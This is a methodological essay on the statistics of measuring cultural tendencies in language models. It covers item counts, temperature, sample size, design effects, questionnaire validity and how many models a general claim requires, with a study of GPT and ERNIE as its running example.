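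Researchers who study language models increasingly analyse their data by item. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, argues for using the item as the unit of analysis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) averages within groups of related prompts before comparing them, and estimates that counting every row of one data set separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) gives an example from real machine-learning results, in which a difference was significant when the analysis counted 90 related pairs of results as independent but not when it grouped the related pairs.

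*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that fresh runs of a prompt may well be independent draws from the answers one model would give to that prompt. A researcher can treat them as independent draws when describing the model's behaviour on that prompt, but they are not independent in the way that different people's answers are.

### Temperature and inflated effect sizes

The d of 2 in the example compares the language effect with the variation between runs. If the run standard deviation were 0.1 instead of 0.5, d would rise from 2 to 10, although the language effect would still be half a point. Adding items also inflates d, because averaging over more ratings makes each run's score vary less. Sixteen items with the same average effect would give a d of 4. The item-based figure, 0.5 / 0.6 or about 0.8, describes how consistent the effect is across items and doesn't rise sharply when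 the model repeats its answers.

The d values of 2, 4 and 10 can't be compared with those from studies of people because they are based on runs. *From Prompts to Constructs* also warns that model answers often vary less than human ones, which distorts effect sizes and standard errors in analyses designed for people.

A researcher can reduce the variation between runs as much as they like by lowering the temperature. At temperature 0, which Lu and colleagues used according to Sun and Wang, d can grow without limit. This is hard to reconcile with effects that were only medium to large, so either GPT's answers varied more than one would expect at this setting or the effect sizes were calculated another way.

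Under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at the new temperature. One reason is that this can move noise from the runs, where a researcher can average it away, to the items, where more runs won't remove it. In the earlier true-or-false test, the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This triples the variance between questions to 1/4.

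Lowering the temperature can also shift the average score. In Miller's second example, the chance of success ranges across questions from 1/3 to 1, with a mean of 2/3. Setting the temperature to 0 raises the mean to 3/4 and makes the variance between questions about five times as large.

Temperature 0 can distort a language effect in the same way. If a model rates an item 4 on 55% of English runs and 5 on the rest, with the percentages reversed in Chinese, the true difference is 0.1 points. At temperature 0 it becomes a full point, because the model always answers 4 in English and 5 in Chinese. If the model instead answers 4 on 95% of English runs and 55% of Chinese runs, and 5 otherwise, the true difference is 0.4 points, but it disappears at temperature 0 because the model always answers 4 in both languages. Such distortions may partly cancel over many items, but they easily might not over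 four. Sun and Wang also ran their own eight models at temperature 0, so their results are open to the same doubt.

Miller recommends leaving the temperature alone and using enough runs to make the run variance small compared with the variance between items. In the example above, 10 runs would be enough. If a model begins its reply with the rating, and the developer lets users see the probability of each possible next fragment, a researcher can skip the runs and calculate the average rating from the probabilities of the digits 1 to 7.

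### How many items a study needs

Miller's formula for the number of questions carries over to language effects if the two things under comparison are the Chinese and English versions of an item instead of two models:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (variance of item effects + run variance in Chinese / K + run variance in English / K) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest effect that the researcher wants to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to a power of 80%. For the example, with a true effect of 0.5 points, the formula gives

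n = 7.85 × (0.36 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) / 0.25 ≈ 11.5

It takes about 14 items, rather than the 12 that Miller's formula gives, because the formula relies on the normal distribution, which is accurate when there are many questions. Miller had large benchmarks in mind, and one of the paper's examples needs 969 questions to detect a gap of three percentage points between two models. With a dozen items, the researcher has to estimate the standard deviation from very little data, and the t-distribution accounts for this.

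The formula can also be solved for the minimum detectable effect of a study with a fixed number of items. The table assumes enough runs to make their noise negligible, which is the most favourable case for a small study. It gives the effect in standard deviations of the item-level effects. The last column gives the share of all possible items on which an effect of that size would go in the predicted direction, assuming the item effects are normally distributed.

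| Items | Miller's formula | With the t-distribution | In points, if item effects have a standard deviation of 0.6 | Share of items in the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.40 | 2.13 | 1.28 | 98% |
| 12 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 81% |
| 30 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 70% |
| 60 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 64% |

A study with four items can reliably detect an effect only if almost every item of that kind would show it. If the true effect is 0.5 points and the spread across items is 0.6, as in the example, the study's power is only about 22%. Repeated with four new items each time, the study would miss the effect in nearly four out of five attempts, even though most items show it.

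In the GPT and ERNIE study, two tasks had four items each and the attribution task had 12, so at the item level only the attribution task had a reasonable chance of detecting an effect that wasn't very uniform across items. But the results of all seven tasks went in the predicted direction, which strengthens the evidence. If language had no systematic effect and each task were equally likely to go either way, seven out of seven in the same direction would have a two-sided p-value of 2/128, or about 0.016. This overstates the evidence, because three of the tasks were collectivism questionnaires whose results are probably correlated. Counting those three as one leaves five out of five and a p-value of about 0.06. That is suggestive, and it is more useful for a claim about new questions than a tiny p-value based on hundreds of runs.

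### Why significant results from small studies are too large

Low power is usually a reason to distrust a study that found nothing, but it's also a reason to distrust the size of an effect that a small study did find. *How big a sample do I need?*, a chapter in an online textbook, illustrates this with simulated studies of two groups of people. With 10 or 20 people per group, the average result varies so much from study to study that a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations is hard to tell from none. Only the studies that happen to overestimate the effect come out significant.

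With four items, a result is significant only if t exceeds 3.18, which requires the average effect to be at least 1.59 times the standard deviation observed across the items. The true ratio in the example is 0.83, so every significant four-item study of this effect must report a ratio at least 1.9 times the real one, however careful the researchers are. Part of the exaggeration comes from items that happened to show large language effects, and part from effects that happened to vary unusually little across items. On average, the significant studies would report an effect of about 0.77 points instead of 0.5.

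Researchers planning a replication who took a ratio of 1.59 at face value would conclude that six items were enough. With the true ratio of 0.83, six items give a power of a little under 40%, so the replication would probably fail, and readers might decide that the effect never existed.

Almost any four items will pass a run-based test, so it doesn't filter out smaller effects, and the published figure is whatever those four items happened to give. Published effects can still be exaggerated if researchers are more likely to write up tasks whose results went in the direction they expected, or if journals are more likely to accept those results.

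### Confidence intervals in small samples

Confidence intervals also need care with so few items. The usual method, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, examined what happens when there are few observations.

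They simulated tests on which a model answers each question correctly with some fixed probability. They drew 100 such probabilities evenly from 0 to 1 and, for each one, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could count how often an interval contained the right one, which is its coverage.

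A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, meaning that it contains the true value 95% of the time. Coverage was 92.5% with 100 questions and lower with fewer. If the simulated model gets every question right or every question wrong, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. When all probabilities of success are equally likely, this happens in half of data sets with three questions and 18% of those with ten. Coverage therefore can't be above about 50% with three questions or 82% with ten, even if every other interval contains the true value.

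Bowyer and colleagues had better results with the Wilson interval, an older method for percentages, and with Bayesian intervals, which start from a range of plausible values and update it with the data. They also tried intervals based on the t-distribution when comparing two models. These had better coverage but were too wide to be useful in small samples, sometimes spanning more than 100 percentage points.

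These figures are for right-or-wrong answers, so among the cultural tasks they apply most directly to the syllogisms. Intervals for average ratings are more reliable, but if the language effects of items are exactly normally distributed, an interval of ±1.96 standard errors from four items still has a coverage of only about 86%. In the worked example, that interval would run from −0.09 to 1.09, and the result would seem to narrowly miss significance. The t-based interval, from −0.45 to 1.45, reflects the uncertainty better but is too wide to be of much use. With only four items, no formula can give an interval that is both narrow and trustworthy unless the researcher adds information from elsewhere.

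### Items that resemble one another

The calculations so far have counted every item as separate evidence, but questionnaires often contain several statements with almost the same meaning, and researchers sometimes produce more items by changing the names and details in old ones. Such items tend to share the original's peculiarities.

Survey statisticians handle this with the design effect, the factor by which the variance of an average grows because observations come in related groups:

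design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of observations in each group, and ρ is the correlation between observations from the same group. Grouping makes no difference when ρ is 0, but when ρ is 1, ten observations from the same group provide only as much information as one.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how well this formula works on language models. One of the benchmarks was GSM-Symbolic, which groups school mathematics problems by the template that generated them. Qiu ran a small mathematics model on the problems, then repeatedly drew sets of 100 and recorded how much the score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the 100 problems all came from different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each.

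The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.74 ≈ 7.7. The 100 problems from 10 templates therefore gave about as much precision as 13 unrelated ones. The standard deviation should grow by the square root of 7.7, or about 2.8 times, but it grew by about 3.5 times. This is because the sets with 100 templates used a large part of the available pool, so they varied less than the formula assumes. Once Qiu allowed for the limited pool, the prediction was almost exact.

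Ordinary 95% intervals, which ignore the templates, contained the right score only 51% of the time in the sets with 10 templates. Resampling whole templates instead of single problems raised this to 85%. Widening the ordinary intervals by the design effect, with ρ estimated from other questions, raised it to 93%. Adding variants helped little, since going from five problems per template to ten lowers the standard deviation by only about 2%, according to Qiu.

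The value of 0.74 can't simply be applied to cultural items. Qiu stresses that ρ depends on both the model and the benchmark, and it was typically below 0.04 for programming tasks from the same software project. The formula is still relevant to Sun and Wang's second experiment, which had 30 stories with four statements each. They appear to have counted the 120 ratings separately. If the language effects of statements about the same story correlate at 0.2, the 120 ratings provide as much information as about 75 independent ones, and at 0.74 as much as about 37. This would make their average of 0.023 points less precise than it looks. They could correct for it by grouping the ratings by story, although *GYROval* cites a threshold of about 50 groups for the standard version of that correction, and they had 30.

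Qiu also found that the formula fitted well on a third benchmark, MATH-500, when the groups were combinations of subject and difficulty. But the extra variation arose because the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, and it disappeared when Qiu kept the mix fixed. If a model's language effect is larger for questions about family than for questions about work, a researcher can likewise decide in advance how many of each to include.

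Repeated runs are the extreme case of related observations. In the worked example, each item forms a group of 100 pairs of answers, with one Chinese and one English answer in each pair. The correlation within a group is the share of the variance that comes from the items, 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.5) ≈ 0.42, and the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.42 ≈ 42. The study's 400 pairs of answers therefore estimate the average language effect no more precisely than nine different items put to the model once in each language.

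## Whether a few items can stand for a cultural trait

Suppose a researcher wants more precision and writes 60 items in which an employee must choose between a family dinner and a deadline, changing only the names, jobs and meals. The answers would give a precise estimate of how a model handles that dilemma but little evidence about collectivism, which also concerns loyalty to friends, deference to elders and credit for shared work.

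Premise 2, that the items represent the trait, therefore depends on how broadly the items cover the trait as well as how many there are. In psychology, construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects the intended trait. It includes content coverage, which means that the items sample every part of the trait. A scale can be reliable, giving consistent scores when a researcher repeats the measurement, even if it measures something other than the intended trait.

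*GYROval* planned its coverage by crossing seven themes, such as family and work, with four roles for the model and eight aspects of values, with an item for each of the 224 combinations. The scores varied with both theme and role. Across 20 models, the share of answers on the secular or emancipative side was 76% for family scenarios and 55% for scientific ones. It was 80% when the models judged someone else's behaviour and 57% when they acted as an agent. The ranking of the models was steadier than the scores, although some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places between roles.

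A study with more items can cover a trait more narrowly. All 60 items in Sun and Wang's first experiment were about how likely a situation was to improve, while the four picture items in the GPT and ERNIE study at least covered family, friends, relatives and colleagues.

### What a longer scale improves

Psychologists usually estimate reliability from the correlations between items across respondents. If people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others, the items have something in common. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens when a researcher makes a scale k times as long by adding similar items:

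new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the original scale. If r is instead the average correlation between pairs of items, the same formula gives the reliability of a scale of k items. The result is one form of Cronbach's alpha, the most common measure of reliability.

If a scale has four items about different situations, and any two items correlate at 0.3, its reliability is 4 × 0.3 / (1 + 3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.63, which is rather low. With 12 items it rises to 3 × 0.63 / (1 + 2 × 0.63) ≈ 0.84, and reaching 0.9 takes 21 items.

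The table compares this scale with one made of rewordings of a single scenario. It assumes that different scenarios have only the trait in common, and that two rewordings of the same scenario correlate at 0.9.

| Items | Reliability, different scenarios | Correlation with the trait, different scenarios | Reliability, rewordings | Correlation with the trait, rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
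| 12 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 60 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Four rewordings have a higher reliability than 60 different scenarios, yet 60 rewordings track the trait less closely than four different scenarios do.

A study of two models can't estimate any of these figures. With only two respondents, the correlation between two items is always 1 or −1, or undefined if both respondents give the same answer to an item. Repeated runs don't help if the researcher asks each item in a fresh conversation, because the random variation in one answer is then independent of the random variation in the next. The reliability of such a scale has to come from research on people or from studies of many models.

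### Scales written for people

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models 29 scales and tasks that measure personality and attitudes to risk. Many personality scales contain statements that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second. Among nearly 21,000 people, the average ratings of the two kinds of statement correlated at −0.69 to −0.82, depending on the trait. Among the models, they correlated at +0.61 to +0.81, so models that gave higher ratings to one kind also tended to give higher ratings to its opposite.

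Meyer and colleagues attribute 81% to 90% of the variation between models to this tendency towards one end of the scale, compared with 9% to 16% of the variation between people. The bias was weaker, but still present, in the most capable models. On scales whose statements all, or nearly all, pointed the same way, the average correlation between items was 0.61. By the Spearman–Brown formula, even a four-item scale with that correlation would have a reliability of 0.86, which many psychologists would find acceptable. When half the statements pointed the other way, reliability fell to around zero. Adding items to a one-sided scale would only have produced a more reliable measure of the tendency to agree.

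This result applies only partly to the GPT and ERNIE study, which compares two languages within one model, so a tendency to agree that is equally strong in both languages cancels out. But if a model agrees more readily with any statement in Chinese, it will look more collectivist in Chinese on a questionnaire that has no reversed statements. Readers can't check whether the questionnaires had reversed statements without the full set of items.

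A related problem concerns factor structure, psychologists' term for which items vary together across respondents. A collectivism score makes sense for people because their answers to the collectivism items tend to rise and fall together. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) found that people's answers to two questionnaires largely followed the expected pattern, while the models' answers had no meaningful pattern. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) also found that the links between items and traits differed substantially between models and people.

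A good alpha doesn't rule this out. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work on three models in which the human structure fitted the answers very badly even where alpha looked good. An apparent match with the human structure can also be a coincidence. According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), random solutions for a 17-item, three-factor questionnaire can reach a similarity above 0.85.

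Some evidence is more positive. *MindShift* (2025) used the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, to test how models respond to psychological prompts. Most models had alphas of around 0.8, similar to those of people, and the questionnaire's own checks for inconsistent answers identified the untrustworthy profiles. But the prompts steered the models towards particular profiles, so the alphas may mostly reflect how consistently a model can play a role.

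### Three assumptions behind cultural surveys

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines three assumptions that researchers make when they give cultural surveys to models. Stability means a model's answers stay the same when only the format of the question changes. Extrapolability means a model's resemblance to a culture on a few issues predicts its resemblance on others. Steerability means a prompt can make a model answer like people from a given country. The experiments used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, mostly at temperature 0 and three runs per question.

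To test stability, the researchers took 180 questions from international opinion surveys, with answers from 15 countries. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of the chosen option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting shifts in a model's answers were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries. So a choice that most researchers would consider trivial could move a model's answers further than a country typically differs from the international average.

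Khan and colleagues also tested stability without asking about values. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and measured which the models preferred. They used 100 pairs for each of psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, which include individualism and long-term orientation. They varied four things: whether the model compared two letters or rated each separately, whether it gave reasons, how many points the scale had, and whether it took the role of a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant. Of the 24 combinations of dimension and change, 13 produced a difference with a p-value below 0.01.

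On individualism and collectivism, the dimension closest to the GPT and ERNIE study, the number of scale points had a small effect (0.069) and the role had a larger one (0.293). The other two changes had no significant effect. The role effect is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it looks, because only the hiring manager worked for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", and a sensible reader might well prefer different letters for such an employer. The roles therefore differed in more than the trivial way Khan and colleagues describe.

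Khan and colleagues tested extrapolability with the Values Survey Module, a questionnaire with 24 questions on Hofstede's six dimensions. Each model answered as a typical person from 13 countries, which made 65 countries in all. They then grouped countries with similar scores on all six dimensions and checked whether fewer dimensions would produce the same groups. They measured agreement with an index that is about 0 for random groupings and 1 for identical ones. Agreement was close to chance with one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 only with most of them. That rise is partly automatic, because the two groupings then use nearly the same data.

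The results for real people were much the same. A country's score on one or two dimensions is a poor guide to its overall cultural profile, which supports a narrow reading of the GPT and ERNIE study. If its items do measure social orientation and cognitive style, the results are about those two traits and can't establish that a model is culturally Chinese in other respects. But Khan and colleagues compared whole dimensions, so their test doesn't show whether four collectivism items can represent collectivism.

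To test steerability, they asked the models to answer the 180 opinion questions as a person from each of the 15 countries. The average distance between a model's answers and those of real people was 6.14 times the average distance between the people of two countries. A prompt optimised by software on half of the questions lowered the ratio to 1.94. On average, people from another country were therefore a better guide to a country's opinions than a model answering as someone from that country.

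Part of the gap may come from comparing single answers with national averages. A model that correctly picks a country's most common answer can still be some way from its average. This could explain much of the 1.94, but hardly the 6.14. In the GPT and ERNIE study, the sentence about being born and living in China made GPT's English answers resemble its Chinese ones. Khan and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that either set resembles the answers of people in China.

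### A neutral option and other changes of format

Khan and colleagues' case study shows how a narrow design can mislead. Mazeika and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality, ranking lives in the United States below lives in China. Their test made the model choose between two outcomes, with no option to indicate no preference.

Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4o every pairing of 11 countries, in both orders, and asked which country's person it would rather save. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others, as in the original study. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, it chose that option every time, so all 11 countries got the same score.

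The two results don't necessarily conflict. A person who thinks all lives are equal might still lean one way when forced to choose, and a developer might have trained the model to pick the neutral answer on sensitive questions. The forced choices may reveal a real pattern, but they don't justify calling it a deeply ingrained bias, since the pattern disappeared when the model had another option. Sun and Wang's midpoint rule could have hidden a difference in the same way.

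*Break the Checkbox* (Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou, 2025) tested models with questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's dimensions. It found that just reordering the answer options made models' answers inconsistent, and that models resembled the cultures in question more closely when they could answer freely. A rigid format can therefore create or hide a cultural pattern.

*LLM-GLOBE* (2024), which compared American and Chinese models, also found that the format mattered. With fixed answer options, the Chinese models seemed to score higher on every cultural dimension, a pattern that a general preference for high numbers would produce. The open-ended answers, though relatively few, gave a more plausible mixture of similarities and differences.

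### Twelve models on a cultural map

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, examined a popular method that turns answers to ten questions into a position on the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map places countries along two axes, from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values. The questions cover topics such as trust, religion, abortion and national pride. Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models these questions in English, using 30 versions of the instructions that differed in tone and in details such as "an average person" versus "a typical individual".

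For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(standard deviation across repeated runs + standard deviation across instructions) / standard deviation between models

GPT-4o's answers about the most important national goals, for example, varied by 0.42 across runs and 1.14 across instructions, while the models' averages varied by 0.67. The first two figures add up to 2.3 times the third, so asking the question once would show little about how GPT-4o differs from other models. This ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 cases (42%) where Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate it. Across all 117, the median was 0.87 and the maximum was 5.56.

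Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but hardly moved Qwen2.5-3B. Rewording a question could also change how reliable it seemed. When Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God", the median ratio for that question was 1.45. It fell to 0.95 when they used the survey's own wording, "How important is God in your life?" The new wording of Sun and Wang's items could also explain part of the difference between their results and those of Lu and colleagues.

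The 42% figure probably overstates the problem, because it describes a single answer to a single version of the instructions. Averaging over all 30 versions would give a much steadier result. Nine of the 12 models were also small, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, though GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of the ten questions. But a low ratio would not prove that the map measures culture. GPT-4o-mini was among the most consistent models, with a median ratio of 0, yet it was about three units away from GPT-4o, further than any change of tone moved a model. As Nguyen and Ahmad point out, consistent answers are necessary for a cultural interpretation but not sufficient.

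Refusals also kept two models off the map, because a position requires answers to all ten questions. Llama 3.1-8B gave no answer to the questions about homosexuality and abortion under any of the 30 instructions, and AceGPT-7B, the only model in the group aimed at Arabic speakers, gave no answer to the one about national pride. The ten remaining models all fell in the self-expressive half, but AceGPT-7B was the model most likely to break that pattern.

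Nguyen and Ahmad filled in AceGPT's missing answer with the midpoint of the scale as an illustration. This put the model closest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. They don't endorse this placement, since it depends on an answer the model never gave. Dropping the question for every model would not be neutral either, because models tend to refuse the sensitive questions on which countries differ most. A ten-question test may have no other questions on the same subject to fall back on, whereas a hundred-question test might.

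### When a short scale is good enough

Short scales work for people. The Values Survey Module has only four questions for each dimension. Psychologists often develop a short scale by giving a long one to many people, keeping the items that best reproduce the full score, and checking that the result predicts relevant behaviour. Four items can then be enough because the researchers have already compared them with the full scale. But they made that comparison using people's answers, and the work on factor structure suggests that the results may not hold for models.

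A better defence of the GPT and ERNIE study is that Lu and colleagues used what they call "a large set of measures", and the results of all seven tasks were in the same direction. If tasks have little in common except the trait, agreement between their results is good evidence for the trait, even if each task has few items.

It therefore matters how much the seven tasks have in common. If the models simply preferred higher numbers in Chinese, their ratings on the three collectivism questionnaires and their estimated probabilities of change would rise. They would also favour the overlapping circles if the options ran from separate to overlapping. This preference could therefore explain five of the seven results. It can't easily explain the attribution task, in which the models gave more weight to circumstances and less to personality, or the syllogisms, in which they rejected more arguments.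 GPT's choice of advertising slogans doesn't fit it either. These three results are the best evidence that the study found more than a preference for higher numbers.

Agreement between questionnaires would, on its own, be much weaker evidence. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects from personality to well-being. One underlying dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the models' scores. It seemed to reflect how willing a model was to claim inner experiences and how far it avoided socially desirable answers. Plisiecki and colleagues conclude that a model's scores on several questionnaires can reflect a single tendency like this rather than the human traits the questionnaires are named after.

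If the defence carries over to models, one might expect a model with a large language effect on one task to have large effects on the others. Sun and Wang's published results for eight models allow a rough check. Across the models, the language effects in the three rating experiments correlate at −0.08, 0.03 and 0.22, so there is no sign of a common trait. But with eight models, even a true correlation of 0.6 could easily produce such figures, and most of the effects were close to zero.

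This test may also be too strict. In people, ten measures of social orientation could distinguish groups even though individuals' scores on them hardly correlated. Similarly, language could shift the average model on every task even if the size of a model's shift on one task didn't predict its size on another. A consistent average effect across many models, on tasks with different formats and including statements that point in opposite directions, would be evidence for this.

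The scores would also have to predict what models do outside the questionnaire, and existing results are discouraging. *GYROval* cites one comparison in which rankings of a model's values from a questionnaire had a median correlation of only 0.04 with rankings from its free-text responses to situations. It also cites a study that found correlations below 0.3 between the values models expressed and their choices in a donation task. In the GPT and ERNIE study, the slogan test comes closest to checking this, though GPT may only have learned advertising conventions.

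## Whether two models can stand for language models in general

If GPT and ERNIE had answered several hundred well-chosen items, and both had clearly given more collectivist answers in Chinese, premises 1 and 2 would be fairly secure. Premise 3, that the models tested represent language models in general, would be no better supported, because all the answers would still come from the same two models.

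Researchers could use such a result to support any of three claims:

1. These two models show the effect.
2. Some models show it.
3. Models in general show it.

The first claim needs only good data on the two models, and the second follows from it because two models count as "some models". The third also covers many models that nobody tested. GPT and ERNIE could both show the effect even if most other models did not.

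Sun and Wang write that the original results, even if accurate, would "at best indicate model-specific differences". That is compatible with the first claim, and therefore with the second. The second claim matters because Lu and colleagues presented their work as a challenge to the assumption that models are culturally neutral. If that assumption means that no model leans towards different cultures in different languages, one counterexample refutes it, however many other models are neutral. The counterexample would still have to satisfy the other premises, but the dispute over premise 3 is about the third claim.

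### When two models are enough

There is a good case for testing only one or two models. As Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, the people who run a few American companies decide what counts as help or harm for hundreds of millions of users. If a model with that many users gives different advice in Chinese and in English, the difference matters regardless of how other models behave. A researcher who limits the conclusion to that model can treat it as a fixed factor, just as the bank could treat its one question as fixed.

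Heavy use of the two models can support a wider claim if that claim is about the answers people receive. Suppose the two models wrote 80% of those answers and had an average language effect of 0.45 points. If the effect in the remaining models were between −0.5 and 0.5, the average over all answers would be between 0.26 and 0.46. A researcher would need usage figures to make this argument, and the result would not describe a typical model.

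The defence also requires that the tested system is the one people use. Most people reach a model through an app, where the developer adds its own instructions and may let the model draw on earlier conversations. A test that sends each item to the model in a fresh session, without the app, omits those instructions and conversations. The conclusion also has to name the models tested, and the title *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* does not name them.

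### The interval from two models

For the third claim, the models are a random factor, and each model's language effect counts as one observation. Suppose a researcher measures the effect very precisely in two models and finds 0.5 points in one and 0.4 in the other. The mean is 0.45 and the standard deviation is about 0.071, so the standard error of the mean is 0.071 / √2 = 0.05.

That looks excellent, since the mean is nine times its standard error. But two observations leave only one degree of freedom, and the t-distribution then requires 12.7 standard errors on either side instead of about two:

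0.45 ± 12.7 × 0.05 ≈ −0.19 to 1.09

The p-value is about 0.07. The interval is so wide because similar effects in two models are weak evidence that the effect is similar in all models. If language effects varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, two models picked at random would still have effects within 0.1 points of each other about 11% of the time.

A third model would help a great deal. If its effect were 0.45, the interval would shrink to between 0.33 and 0.57. If its effect were −0.1, the interval would run from −0.53 to 1.07, and the agreement between the first two models would look like chance.

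An interval based on the t-distribution doesn't account for what researchers may already know about how much language effects vary between models. If earlier work had shown that these effects usually have a standard deviation of only 0.1 between models, the interval from the same two models would be 0.31 to 0.59. With a known standard deviation of 0.5, it would be −0.24 to 1.14. Outside knowledge could therefore make a two-model study informative, but it has to come from studies of many models on similar tasks.

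A sign test counts only the direction of each model's effect, so it doesn't need a standard deviation. Two models would agree half the time even if positive and negative effects were equally common. As with items, at least six models have to agree for the two-sided p-value to fall below 0.05. A researcher who predicted the direction of the effect in advance could use a one-sided test, which requires five.

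The last column of the next table gives the smallest share of all models that could have the effect and still produce a unanimous sample at least 5% of the time.

| Models tested, all with an effect in the same direction | Two-sided p-value | Smallest share of all models compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 22% |
| 5 | 0.063 | 55% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 61% |
| 8 | 0.008 | 69% |
| 20 | 0.000002 | 86% |

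So even if two models both show the effect, more than three quarters of models could lack it. All these figures assume that the researcher picked the models at random and independently.

Haslett and colleagues' study shows the benefit of testing more models. They gave 20 models, ten American and ten Chinese, a 36-item questionnaire on moral values and compared the answers with those of about 500 people from each country. All 20 models answered more like Americans. The measure somewhat favours Americans, because even the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people, but every model leaned further that way than those averages did. The paper lists ten companies as the makers of the 20 models. If each company is counted only once, ten out of ten still gives a p-value of 0.002.

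This is much better evidence for a general claim than the tiny p-values in the paper's regressions. The regressions compared every participant with every model, which makes more than 20,000 pairs for the moral questionnaire, but having more participants doesn't increase the number of models tested.

Even six models are few for estimating how much models vary. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether conversation memory changed the rate of certain errors in six models. It analysed the models first as a fixed factor and then as a sample from a broader population, and notes that the second analysis estimates the variance between models very imprecisely. The effect of memory stayed large in the second analysis, but that analysis only let the models differ in their general error rate and assumed that memory had the same effect in all of them. Premise 3 requires an analysis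 that also lets the effect vary, because a claim about models in general depends on how much the effect differs between them.

### Which models the claim is about

A random sample needs a population to come from, and "language models in general" could mean several things.

"Language models in general" could mean all released models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, mention a public leaderboard with more than 2,000 of them. A researcher could sample randomly from such a list, but it includes every uploaded variant, even models that hardly anyone uses, and omits models that developers keep private. The phrase could also mean the models in wide use, a much smaller group. A researcher could test nearly all of these, and the remaining uncertainty would then come mostly from the test items. Many readers care most about future models, but nobody can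 sample those, so a claim about them needs an argument for why they should resemble present ones.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) discusses the same problem in research on the inner workings of models. If researchers find a mechanism in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, it's unclear which other models should have it, or why. As one possible basis for an answer, the paper describes the hypothesis that larger models trained on more data converge on similar internal representations. If this is right, a result from one large model might extend more safely to other large models than to small ones.

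Model size matters when choosing which models to test. It predicts performance on ability tests so strongly that statistical methods borrowed from research on people tend to measure size instead of separate abilities, as Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Human populations have no equivalent of model size. If language effects also depend on size, two large commercial models are a poor guide to the small ones that run on a phone.

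### Why models are not independent draws

Even a long list of models may contain fewer independent cases than models. Developers train on much the same public text. Many build on a base model that another company has published, or train a new model on the output of an older one (distillation). Later training is also similar, because companies reward the kinds of answers that human raters prefer. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that this can push models towards agreement and socially desirable replies. An effect that appears in two models might therefore have a single source.

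To measure how alike models are, Kim and colleagues calculated how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. For 349 models on another, it was 42% compared with 13%. In the larger data set, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. Accurate models agreed more than inaccurate ones even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer made the same choice on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

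*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with models that failed a question choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, which was worse than the best single model (90.5%).

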